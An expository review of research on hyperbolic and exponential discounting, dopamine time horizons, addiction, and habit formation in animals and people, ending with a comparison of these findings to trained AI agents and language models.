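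They tested the whole agent on a version of Mazur's animal task. One lever gives a fixed reward after a fixed delay, and the other gives a different reward after a delay that the experimenter adjusts until the animal chooses both levers equally often. If the animal discounts exponentially, adding one second to the fixed delay always adds one second to the adjusted delay. If it discounts hyperbolically and the second reward is twice as large, adding one second to the fixed delay adds two seconds to the adjusted delay. The simulated agent followed the hyperbolic pattern, even though each learner inside it discounted exponentially. A few dozen learners were enough to approximate the pattern closely.

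Experiments can test whether brains contain such a mixture. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine release in three parts of the rat striatum. Rats heard tones that announced a possible sugar pellet after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. In the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, the response to the 0.6-second tone was almost as large as the response to an immediate, unexpected pellet. In the dorsolateral striatum, towards the upper outer edge, the response to the tone was much smaller than the response to the pellet. The estimated discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral part, slower in the dorsomedial part and slowest in the ventral part. The same order appeared in a task where rats poked their noses into ports whose chances of giving a reward kept changing.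 Dopamine responses in the dorsolateral striatum reflected only the most recent rewards, while those in the ventral striatum reflected a much longer history.

A long horizon can also slow learning. In another task, one tone led to sugar 75% of the time, another 25% of the time and a third never. After 15 days of training, the ventral striatum still responded positively to the third tone. Mohebi and colleagues explain this with a simulated network in which the ventral part has a horizon that spans several trials. Some sugar always arrives within that span, whichever tone has just played, so the ventral part takes longer to learn how the tones differ.

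In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread among individual dopamine neurons in mice. Each of four odours was followed by water after a different delay, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while the responses of others fell gradually as the delay grew. Across 50 neurons, the estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. An exponential curve fitted the responses of individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one, as the mixture explanation requires, although an earlier study in monkeys found the opposite.

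The same mice also moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. Activity ramped up in 53 of 90 dopamine neurons and down in 32. Masset and colleagues show that differences in the neurons' discount factors can explain both patterns. A neuron's activity ramps up if value rises faster than its own discount factor implies, and down if value rises more slowly. They recorded 43 neurons in both tasks, and the neurons' discount factors were correlated across the two (r = 0.45). That suggests the discount factor is at least partly a property of the cell.

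A range of discount factors would also be useful to an animal. With a single γ of 0.5, a reward of 1 that is one step away and a reward of 8 that is four steps away both have a value of 0.5, so the value alone can't distinguish them. With a second γ of 0.9, their values are 0.9 and 5.2. Masset and colleagues could estimate from the neurons' combined responses when the water would come.

These experiments show that the components of the mixture exist. They don't show that the mixture causes preference reversals, because the animals never had to choose between a sooner and a later reward. Mohebi and colleagues leave open whether animals become impatient near a reward because the fast-discounting regions take over. The time scale is also a problem, because the longest delay in either study was 12 seconds, while people reverse their choices over days and months.

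### Uncertainty about the reward

A second explanation, with the same mathematics, treats discounting as an allowance for the risk that a future reward will never arrive. The shop may close, or someone else may eat the fruit. Said (2018) interprets discounting this way in *Hyperbolic discounting*, as does Murphy. If the risk per day is constant and known, a reward's value should fall exponentially with delay.

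In 1998 the biologist Peter Sozou asked what happens when the risk of losing a reward is constant but unknown. Let r now be the unknown daily risk, and suppose that before any waiting it follows an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the reward's chance of surviving a delay D over the possible values of r gives 1/(1 + kD) again. A sensible person could therefore discount hyperbolically, because a reward that has survived for a month was probably never in much danger.

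This explains the shape of the curve, but Dasgupta and Maskin show that it can't explain why people change their minds. Take k = 0.2 per day again and the choice between $50 in 30 days and $100 in 40 days. At the start the values are 7.1 and 11.1, so the person plans to wait. Suppose 30 days pass and both offers still stand. This suggests the risk is lower than the person thought, so their average estimate of it falls from 0.2 to 0.2/(1 + 0.2 × 30), or about 0.029 per day. The $100, now 10 days away, is worth 100/(1 + 0.029 × 10), or about 78, compared with 50 for the money available now. The person still prefers to wait, because their discounting has become shallower, and a reversal would need it to become steeper.

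The term "hyperbolic discounting" covers two different findings. When people consider two pairs of rewards today, one near and one distant, they may be more patient about the distant pair. They may also change their minds about a single pair as it gets closer. Sozou's model predicts only the first finding.

To explain why people change their minds, Dasgupta and Maskin assume that it is uncertain *when* a reward will come. Suppose a blackbird can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries, worth 10, will probably ripen on day 10, and the blackberries, worth 15, on day 20. Each may ripen early, with a 4% chance for each day before the expected one, and crows strip the bushes at a rate of 10% a day. By their formula, the raspberries have an expected value of 4.7 at the start and the blackberries 5.6, so the bird watches the blackberries. On day 9, with neither ripe, the values are 9.1 for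 the raspberries and 7.8 for the blackberries, so the bird does well to switch. Much of the blackberries' initial value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and much of that chance has gone.

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that evolution gave animals urges that lead to the right choice in typical situations. The urges lead to the wrong choice when the timing is unusual, as it may be when an experimenter offers rewards on fixed dates. The argument is ingenious, but they offer a model and no new experiment, and their result depends on how the chance of a reward arriving early is spread over time.

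### Mistakes in valuing delayed money

Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation for people's choices about money, because the hyperbolic curve also appears when experimenters tell participants to assume there is no risk. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, gave that instruction and tested whether the curve reflects a preference at all. They suspected that people find delayed payments hard to evaluate and miscalculate their value.

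In one experiment, 500 people said what amount now would be as good as a later payment, such as $50 in 12 months. They also valued $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4% each time, and paid immediately. The correct answer to the second question is about $31, regardless of time preferences. Yet people's choices followed the same pattern in both tasks. When valuing the shrunken payments, they undervalued those that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. With real delays, their implied yearly discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the shrinking task it fell by 4.8 points, or 86% as much. A standard estimate of β from the shrinking task was 0.85, which economists would normally take as evidence of present bias.

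A person who isn't sure how to value a delayed payment may give an answer too close to the middle. Such answers are too low when the delay is short and too high when it is long, so a curve drawn through them looks hyperbolic. Three further results fit this explanation. People's answers in the two tasks were correlated (r = 0.34). Impatience fell only a tenth as strongly among participants who felt certain of their answers and gave the same answer twice as it did among the others. The curve became more hyperbolic when the researchers wrote the amounts or dates as sums, so that $40 appeared as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12".

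Someone's revealed discounting can therefore be hyperbolic even if their preferences are exponential. But Enke and colleagues also found an effect that mistakes did not explain. When they moved both payments four or six months further away, participants discounted about 4 percentage points less per year. In the shrinking task, the equivalent change had the opposite effect. So people do seem to give extra weight to rewards that are available now, though much less than the steepness of the curve would suggest.

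This is probably the best explanation of the three for most of the curve in studies of money. It explains less about pigeons, which don't choose from written lists of payments, or about someone looking at a cigarette. Enke and colleagues think similar errors may affect choices about consumption, but they tested only money and food-delivery vouchers.

### How stable is a person's discounting?

In most experiments on reversals, participants answer all the questions on one day. To see whether people change their minds, researchers have to ask again later, and even then the reason for a change may be unclear. Suppose someone chooses fruit on Monday as their snack for Friday, then takes chocolate on Friday. Perhaps they switched because the chocolate was available immediately. Or perhaps they cared less about healthy eating by Friday, and on Monday would have chosen fruit even for that same afternoon.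 Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by also asking on Monday about Monday's snack.

Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, reports a study with Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway that surveyed 153 students every two weeks for 12 weeks. The students chose between tickets for earlier and later draws for a $300 prize. They grew less patient over the weeks, even about identical choices such as a draw today or one in four weeks. This drift explained 72% of the cases in which students departed from their earlier plans. Wiegand suggests that the drift might be specific to these students or a result of answering the same questions so often, and doesn't take it as a general law.

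The difference between temptation and a change in preferences matters when helping people keep to their plans. A locked savings account protects someone who will be tempted when the money comes within reach, but it may harm someone whose preferences have simply changed.

Despite this drift, people who discount steeply tend to keep doing so. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites work by Kirby and colleagues in which people's discount rates had a test-retest reliability of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year, where 1 would be perfect. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* compares the one-year figure to the reliability of personality traits. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* reports lower correlations, between 0.52 and 0.59, across three sessions.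 These findings are consistent with Wiegand's result, since everyone in a group can become less patient while the steepest discounters remain the steepest.

Acute stress does not seem to change how people discount delayed money. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) pooled the available experiments in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* and found no effect.

### Steep discounting and addiction

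People with addictions discount money more steeply on average than other people, but the two groups overlap a great deal. *The Effects of Citalopram and Thalamic Dopamine D2/3 Receptor Availability on Decision-Making* cites a meta-analysis that found a difference of about half a standard deviation for clinical groups with alcohol dependence. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen control about 64% of the time. For gambling disorder, *Impulsivity in Gambling Disorder and problem gambling* found a difference of 0.66 standard deviations across 13 datasets. It also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, so the true difference may be smaller.

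The relationship also depends on what researchers measure. According to *The Predictive Value of Impulsivity and Risk-Taking Measures for Substance Use*, a meta-analysis by Amlung and colleagues found that discounting was more closely related to how severe a person's drug problems were than to how much or how often they used. Some studies find no difference. In *Decomposing decision mechanisms in female substance use disorder*, women with and without a substance use disorder discounted gains at nearly the same rate.

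Steep discounting could lead to addiction, or drug use could make people discount more steeply. To separate these possibilities, *Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders* followed people for a year. Those who discounted more steeply at the start tended to meet more of the criteria for a substance use disorder by the end. The association was very small, though the researchers put the probability that it was real at 99%.

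If drug use steepened discounting only while it lasted, people should become more patient after they stop. *Risky Decision-Making but Not Delay Discounting Improves during Inpatient Treatment* tested 37 patients after two weeks without drugs or alcohol and again after six. They got better at a gambling task that rewards caution, but their discounting stayed the same. They may have been steep discounters all along, or drugs may cause changes that take longer than a month to undo. Brain-scan studies don't settle this either. *Individual Differences in Dopamine Are Associated with Reward Discounting in Clinical Groups* pooled them and found that lower measures of dopamine function went with steeper discounting in people with addictions, but not reliably in healthy adults. Steep discounting probably contributes a little to addiction, and addiction may also steepen discounting.

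*The problems with delay discounting* (Bailey, Romeu and Finn, 2021) objects to treating delay discounting as a core cause of psychological disorders. They argue that it is only modestly related to these disorders and not specific to any of them, so a steep discount rate can't explain why one person becomes addicted and another develops a different problem.

A single discount rate also fails to describe how one person treats different rewards. *Observed and Normative Discount Functions in Addiction and other Diseases* reviews studies in which users of cigarettes, heroin, cocaine and alcohol all discounted their own drug more steeply than money. Craving might explain some of this difference. Suppose a smoker discounts everything with a k of 0.02 per day, so that a reward 10 days away keeps 83% of its value. If craving doubles the value of a cigarette available now, the smoker will want 2.4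 cigarettes in 10 days to give up one today. A researcher who assumes that only delay matters will calculate a k of 0.14 for cigarettes, seven times the true figure.

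## When does a repeated action become a habit?

A smoker who lights a cigarette with every morning coffee may do so simply because the coffee triggers the action, without craving the cigarette or weighing it against anything later. From the outside, this smoker looks the same as one who lights up for the nicotine. Similarly, a rat may press a food lever because it wants the food, or because it always presses when it sees the lever.

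### The devaluation test

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson solved this problem in the early 1980s with a test called *outcome devaluation*. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then feed the rats pellets away from the lever and inject them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, repeating this until the rats refuse the pellets. (In other versions, the rats eat until they are full.) Finally, the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenters count the presses. The rats should press less than rats that still like the pellets if they were pressing to get them, but just as much if they were pressing out of habit.

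The devaluation is necessary because both kinds of rat press the lever as long as the pellets are good. The final test must also be run without pellets. If pressing still produced them, the rat would get something disgusting after each press, and that experience would weaken even a pure habit. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as other rats when no pellets came, but less once pellets did come.

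In Adams's 1982 experiment, rats that had earned 100 pellets before the devaluation pressed the lever less afterward. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that animals form habits when they stop experiencing a link between how much they do and how much they get, not because of the amount of practice itself. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer finds out what happens when it presses more or less. Some reward schedules weaken the link from the start. If food becomes available about once a minute and the next press collects it, pressing faster brings hardly any more food, whereas if one press in ten brings food on average, pressing twice as fast brings twice as much. Even brief training with the weaker link encourages habits.

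In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats still pressed less for alcohol if they had just drunk some, even after at least 100 training sessions. This may be because about one press in three delivered alcohol, so pressing more brought more of it.

Failing the devaluation test doesn't prove that an action is a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored devaluation after 2 and 8 training sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. The rats with the least training had little time to form a habit. They also didn't clearly prefer the lever they had trained on to an unfamiliar one, so they may not yet have learned which action produced the food.

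### Two circuits in the striatum

*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (Oh and Collins, 2025) summarises experiments on rodents in which damage to the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the middle of the brain, disrupted goal-directed learning but left habit formation intact. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum did the opposite. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, cite four studies in which animals with a disrupted dorsolateral striatum remained sensitive to devaluation.

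People seem to have circuits similar to those in rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a brain-scan study of a devaluation task. People did better if they had strong connections between the prefrontal cortex and the caudate, which roughly corresponds to the dorsomedial striatum in rats. They did worse if they had strong connections between the premotor cortex and the back of the putamen, which roughly corresponds to the dorsolateral striatum.

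*Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* reports recordings from both regions in rats. The difference between the regions' activity faded with long training, and activity in either region was only weakly related to whether a given rat responded to devaluation. It would therefore be too simple to say that control moves from one region to the other as a habit forms.

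### Competition by certainty

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation of how the brain selects between goal-directed control and habit. They treated goal-directed control as model-based and habit as model-free. In their account, each system estimates the value of an action and how far off that estimate might be, and the system with the less uncertain estimate controls the action.

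Early in training, the model-based system has the advantage because a single discovery about the food changes its estimate for every action that leads to the food. The model-free system updates its estimates one step at a time, working backward. With more training, its stored values become precise because they reflect many experiences. On this account, planning never becomes fully precise because working through many possible steps requires shortcuts.

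Suppose planning typically misjudges an action's value by 0.2, however long the training lasts, while the error in the stored value is 1 divided by the square root of the number of trials. After 4 trials the stored value is off by 0.5, so planning controls the action. The two are equally accurate after 25 trials. After 100 trials the stored value is off by 0.1, and habit takes over. If an experimenter then makes the food disgusting, the model-free system's estimate of the error in its stored value stays the same, because that estimate is based on past experience and the system has had no new experience of the lever.

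The theory also helps explain why rats that train with a choice between two responses tend to remain goal-directed, a finding that de Wit and colleagues discuss. Each response gets less practice, so its stored value takes longer to become precise. The theory is weakest in assuming that planning stays imprecise. Predicting that a lever will produce a pellet takes only one step, and it isn't obvious why a rat should still get this wrong after hundreds of presses. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues suggested in 2011 that the main drawback of planning is the time it takes. On their account, the brain plans only when a better estimate is worth the delay.

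### The two-step task

Devaluation gives researchers only one brief test per animal or person. In 2011 Daw and colleagues introduced a task that looks for both kinds of control over hundreds of choices. In a popular version, a player chooses between two spaceships. The left ship flies to a red planet 70% of the time and to a blue planet 30% of the time, and the right ship does the reverse. On each planet the player makes another choice, which may pay a reward, and the chances of a reward drift slowly. The table shows what each system would choose next after a trip on the left ship:

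| Where the left ship went | Reward? | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red planet (usual) | Yes | Left | Left |
| Red planet (usual) | No | Right | Right |
| Blue planet (rare) | Yes | Left | Right |
| Blue planet (rare) | No | Right | Left |

Model-free and model-based players choose differently after a rare trip. If the trip leads to a reward on the blue planet, a model-free player chooses the same ship again, while a model-based player switches to the other ship because it is more likely to return to the blue planet. Most people's choices mix the two patterns.

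Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan objected in 2015 that a model-free player can produce the model-based pattern. Over many trials, the player could learn a separate value for each ship depending on where the last reward appeared. Taking the right ship after a reward on blue would then be a well-practised response to a cue and require no planning.

Another imitation uses the successor representation. Such a learner stores a prediction of which states it will visit and combines it with its current estimate of the reward in each (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive representations*). Here it would store 0.3 for reaching the blue planet from the left ship and 0.7 for reaching it from the right ship. If blue is now worth 1 and red 0, the ships are worth 0.3 and 0.7, so the learner switches to the right ship without imagining a journey. Mugan and colleagues point out that it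 would adapt quickly to a simple devaluation too. It would adapt slowly if the ships began flying to different planets, because its stored predictions would be wrong.

People may also score low on planning, and so look model-free, only because they misunderstood the task. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in 2020 that clearer instructions made behaviour in this task almost entirely model-based.

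### Trying to create habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the first success in 2009. They taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks when certain images appeared, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that longer training makes people more likely to repeat an action after it stops being useful, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Half of them had 6 training trials and the others had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. The students with more training were no more likely to keep pressing the useless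 pedal.

Two of the other attempts closely copied Tricomi's experiment. In one, the three-day group pressed an average of 11,407 times during training and the one-day group 2,105 times, yet both groups cut back equally on pressing for the snack they had eaten. In a faster test at the end, participants saw the image for each snack 27 times and were told to respond only for the one they preferred. They pressed about 22 times for that snack and fewer than 3 times for the other.

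A difference in instructions may have contributed to Tricomi's 2009 result. Her participants heard only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want a snack. For the one-day group that was the day of the test, but for the three-day group it was two days earlier. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. They think the difference is minor, but Tricomi's three-day group might have kept pressing because the instruction was less fresh in their minds.

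Two later attempts to replicate Tricomi's experiment also found no effect of longer training. Pool and colleagues ran it at several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues ran it with participants in a brain scanner, as in the original. In both studies, most participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after one day of training, and both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further practice adds nothing.

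Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran the experiment on 107 people with money instead of food, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participants money. Of these participants, 66% clearly changed their behaviour, and most of the rest changed it somewhat. The proportion who clearly changed was higher after three days of training (77%) than after one (56%), the opposite of what we would expect if longer training strengthened habits. In this experiment and the two earlier ones, people who still rated the devalued outcome as pleasant were less likely to stop pressing for it. But the correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.32, so failed devaluation probably explains only some of the persistent pressing.

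Habits show up more reliably when people have little time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues taught people to respond to four symbols with different key presses, over one session or four days, then swapped the correct responses for two of the symbols. After the longer training, people gave the old responses more often, but only when they had to answer within a fraction of a second.

Oh and Collins found the same pattern without requiring fast responses. Participants steered a figure through a small maze by pressing a key at each position, for either 200 or 600 trials, and then learned a second version in which two of the keys had swapped. In the test, they had three seconds for each response and could correct themselves. The group with more practice mistakenly pressed the original keys more often between about 0.5 and 1.5 seconds into the response period, but the difference had largely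 disappeared by the end of the three seconds.

This suggests that practice creates habits in people within days or even an hour, but that people override them when they have time. That explains why devaluation tests without time pressure rarely detect them. The other classic test of habit, in which rewards begin to arrive whether or not the person acts, also failed to detect them in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, however, reports an effect of training length and suggests that most laboratory training has been too short and too concentrated to resemble everyday life.

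### How long everyday habits take

Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, reviewed 20 studies of health habits and found four that had measured how long the habits took to form. In a study by Phillippa Lally and colleagues, people took up a healthy activity involving food, drink or exercise. The median time for the activity to become about as automatic as it was going to get was 66 days, much longer than the 21 days of popular belief, and times ranged from 18 to 254 days. In another study the median was 59 days, but only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. People who stretched every morning took 106 days on average, and those who stretched in the evening took 154.

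These figures come from questionnaires about whether people act without thinking, not whether they ignore a change in the outcome's value. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that repetition made responses feel more automatic but did not make people more likely to persist with them when the outcomes changed value.

In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) used over 12 million observations of gym attendance and over 40 million of hospital handwashing instead of questionnaires. They trained a model to predict each person's behaviour from its context, and considered a habit formed once the behaviour became about as predictable as it would get. This took an average of about six months for the gym and a few weeks for handwashing, according to Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form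 Habits*.

The most predictable gymgoers also responded least to a programme designed to increase attendance. Buyalskaya and colleagues compare this to insensitivity to devaluation, and it is probably the closest thing to a devaluation test at this scale. There are other possible explanations, though. Someone who already goes four times a week has less room to go more often, and a person may be predictable because of a work schedule.

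### Does a habit need a reward?

In the account by Daw, Niv and Dayan, a habit rests on a stored value, which past rewards built up. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, contrast this with an older idea, that an action grows stronger simply because one repeats it. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned this idea into a model of habit and goal-directed control in 2019. Each time someone performs an action in a given situation, its habit strength H moves a fraction α of the way towards 1:

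H(new) = H + α(1 − H)

Each time a person repeats an action, its habit strength moves a fraction α of the remaining distance to 1, and the strength of alternative actions falls by the same fraction. With α at 0.05, an action that starts at 0 reaches 0.51 after 14 repetitions and 0.95 after about 60. Reward isn't part of the formula and matters only at the beginning, because people tend to repeat actions that get them what they want.

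The two accounts differ on what happens when a habit no longer produces a reward. Suppose an electrician moves the light switch in someone's kitchen. If the habit depends on a stored value, each failed reach for the old place lowers that value and weakens the habit. But if it depends on repetition, each failed reach strengthens it slightly, and it weakens only when the person deliberately reaches somewhere else. Both accounts predict that the action continues in a devaluation test without feedback, so the standard evidence for habits can't distinguish between them.

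Greenstreet and colleagues found action prediction errors in mice, the kind of signal that the repetition account requires. Evidence from everyday behaviour is weaker. Zhang and colleagues put motion sensors on people's toothbrushes for about three weeks and used a formula based on repetition to predict whether they would brush the next day. According to the journal version, *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems*, the formula did better than questionnaires but no better than simple summaries of how often people had brushed before.

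Miller and colleagues also describe how habit combines with goals. Instead of one system taking over, each action gets a total made up of its goal-directed value and its habit strength, and the person tends to do whatever has the highest total. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, use a formula of this kind for animated characters:

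total = w × goal value + (1 − w) × habit strength

Here w is the weight on goals, which falls when the character is tired or under stress.

### Compulsion: strong habits or weak goals?

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may wash their hands repeatedly while knowing that they are clean. Claire Gillan and colleagues suspected that such compulsions are habits out of control, and tested patients on an earlier version of the shock-avoidance task. After three training trials for each warning signal, patients did as well as people without the disorder. After another 30, patients pressed more often than the others to avoid a shock that could no longer reach them, which suggests that they had formed a habit faster.

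However, a devaluation test measures only the balance between the two systems. Someone may keep pressing because the habit is unusually strong, or because the goal-directed system is too weak to stop an ordinary habit. In a follow-up with brain scans, patients again did worse, and their failures were associated with abnormal activity in the caudate, a region that supports goal-directed control.

In a 2016 study, Gillan and her colleagues gave the two-step task to more than 1,400 people online, along with questionnaires about a range of psychiatric symptoms. People who scored high on compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts relied less on model-based choice, and this pattern held across the usual diagnoses. The result is ambiguous because a low model-based score on the task doesn't show that someone has strong habits.

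The five failed experiments, which Gillan co-authored, further weaken the excess-habit explanation. If 11,000 key presses don't make healthy people fail a devaluation test, failing that test is poor evidence of strong habits. Gillan and her co-authors concluded that compulsive people's failures more likely reflect a problem with goal-directed control. Oh and Collins note that performance on such tasks also tends to correlate with measures of goal-directed control but not with measures of real-life habits. Weak goal-directed control is therefore the better-supported explanation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, though it may not hold for every disorder. In Tourette syndrome, which causes tics, failures on a devaluation test were related to connections between the putamen and the motor cortex, which fits an excess of habit.

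### A habit is not a form of impatience

Someone who discounts steeply still responds to outcomes, and may change their choice if a reward gets bigger or arrives sooner. A habit does not respond to either change until the person has new experience of the action or deliberately overrides the habit. Habit also differs from craving, which can change as soon as the body's needs do. When the salt-starved rats saw the lever they had learned to avoid, they were immediately drawn to it, whereas a habit would have kept them away.

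A habit can also lead people to do things whose benefits are far off. Zhang and colleagues chose to study toothbrushing because it is simple, frequent and usually done in the same place. Those features help an action become habitual, however long its benefits take to arrive. Suppose a tired person gives going straight to bed a goal value of 0.6 and brushing their teeth first only 0.4, because tooth decay is years away. Based on goals alone, they would go to bed. But if brushing has a habit strength of 0.9, going straight to bed has none, and w is 0.5, the totals are 0.65 for brushing and 0.3 for bed, so they brush. The habit has outweighed an impatient preference, though an observer might mistake this for patience.

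Habits can also preserve an old time preference. On the value-based account, a stored value reflects the discount factor (γ) that applied when the person learned it. Suppose someone with a γ of 0.7 per day repeatedly chooses between a reward of 6 now and one of 10 in two days. The later reward is worth 4.9 to them, so they get used to taking the 6. If their γ then rises to 0.9, the later reward is worth 8.1, and a person who works out the consequences will switch immediately. A person who relies on stored values will keep taking the 6 until new experience corrects those values, and will look as impatient as before.

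## Where does the comparison between brains and trained agents break down?

New experience can correct a person's outdated stored values. Most language models in use never get such a correction, because reward stops changing their weights once their developers release them. Differences like this one limit what research on people and animals can predict about an agent's time preferences. The table shows which parts of that research carry over:

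| | People and animals | Trained agents | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount functions | Summarise choices between sooner and later rewards | Summarise the same kind of choices | Yes |
| Outcome devaluation | Tests whether an action depends on its outcome | Tests the same thing, if the outcome can lose its value | Yes |
| Learning from reward | Continues throughout life | Usually ends at release | In part |
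| Delay | Time that the animal waits through | Steps, tokens or words about time | In part |
| Habit and planning | Partly separate brain circuits | Perhaps no separate parts | In part |
| Bodily needs | Rise and fall | Absent unless engineers add them | No |
| Exposure to writing about impatience | None in animals | Extensive in language models | Only for agents never trained on text |

### Learning usually stops at release

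Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, note that developers fix an agent's weights at deployment and rarely or never update them afterwards. An agent that works out how to handle a difficult request today starts from scratch when the same request comes tomorrow. A rat presses a lever less once the pellets it earns disgust it, but a deployed coding agent that habitually runs an unnecessary command can keep running it without the habit weakening, however often it does so. Repeated use also cannot strengthen a cue's pull on the agent, whereas Robinson and Berridge propose that repeated drug use strengthens the pull of drug cues. Any habit or craving such an agent has must come from its training or from the text it is currently processing.

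Text can change an agent's behaviour quickly, though. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes a memory system for agents, tested it on 97 simulated banking enquiries. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and wrote a rule that it could look up later. With the model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as one without the memory, and 2.6 times as often when it also saw the correct solution after a failure. A note can take effect the first time an agent reads it, so the discounting revealed by the agent's choices could change suddenly while its weights stay the same.

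A few models keep learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. The feedback usually comes within an hour, too soon to penalise a fault that appears a month later. Each update also pools billions of tokens from many conversations, whereas an animal learns from its own experience. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model repaired a damaged version of itself by adjusting its own weights.

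Dopamine also affects what an animal does in the moment, since mice licked less on trials where researchers suppressed it. Training reward doesn't affect behaviour in this way. It comes from outside the model and changes the weights directly, as the philosopher Iwan Williams points out in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), so the model needn't represent it. Reward could therefore shape an agent's behaviour thoroughly without producing anything that works like wanting.

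### Needs that rise and fall

Food is worth more to a hungry rat than to one that has just eaten. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built this into the definition of reward. In their theory the body has a set point for each need, such as a normal level of blood sugar, and D is the distance from it. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

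r = D(before) − D(after)

They use this to argue that animals have a reason to discount. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of energy. It can eat now and have no shortfall for the next three steps, or it can wander until the shortfall is 8, remain at 8 for a step, and then eat. The rewards are 4, 0, 0 for eating now and −4, 0, 8 for eating later. Both add up to 4, so a learner with a γ of 1 has no reason to avoid the route that lets its shortfall double. With a γ of 0.9, eating now has a return of 4 and eating later has a return of about 2.5.

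Keramati and Gutkin's argument depends on defining reward as a *change* in need. If the animal were instead penalized at every step with a shortfall, it would prefer to eat now even without discounting. But if they are right, animals are impatient partly because they have to keep their bodies stable. A language model rewarded for passing tests, with no discounting (γ = 1), has no body to keep stable, so this explanation gives no reason to expect it to be impatient.

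A person's discounting may also vary from hour to hour with their needs. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, found that hungry people discounted food much more steeply, and that the effect on other goods was about a quarter as large. Other results are less consistent. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* lists six studies in which 18 to 24 hours without nicotine left smokers' discounting of money unchanged, and several others in which it became steeper. Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022), in *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, calculated effects from 23 studies. The effects of sleep deprivation were close to zero, while those of opioid deprivation ranged from 0.42 to 1.72 standard deviations. They add that deprivation may change how much people value an outcome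 without changing how they discount delay.

A language model with the same weights and input has the same chance of choosing the sooner reward at any time of day. It could still reproduce the opioid result, because the participants in those studies only imagined being in withdrawal, and a model can respond to the same instruction without having any need.

### Delays that nobody waits through

The mice in the dopamine experiments waited several seconds for their water. But a language model does not wait a year when it processes the words "in one year", and that phrase is about as long as "in one day".

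When engineers build a discount into training, it matters whether the discount applies per token or over real time. Suppose a coding agent has a discount factor (γ) of 0.9999 per token. A ten-minute test run that returns 100 tokens of output reduces the weight of a later reward by about 1%, while a minute of written reasoning that fills 5,000 tokens reduces it by about 39%. The agent would learn to avoid reasoning, even though it takes less time than the test run, and would have little reason to avoid waiting.

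Models also estimate durations poorly. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models to estimate how long each of 68 tasks would take them. The median estimate was about six times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. In longer jobs with tools, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds after working for ten minutes. The explanation is that a model receives tokens and has no clock unless someone puts the time in its input. GPT-5 and GPT-4o are now more than a year old, but this explanation should apply to newer models too. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) proposes that models use token count as a substitute for elapsed time.

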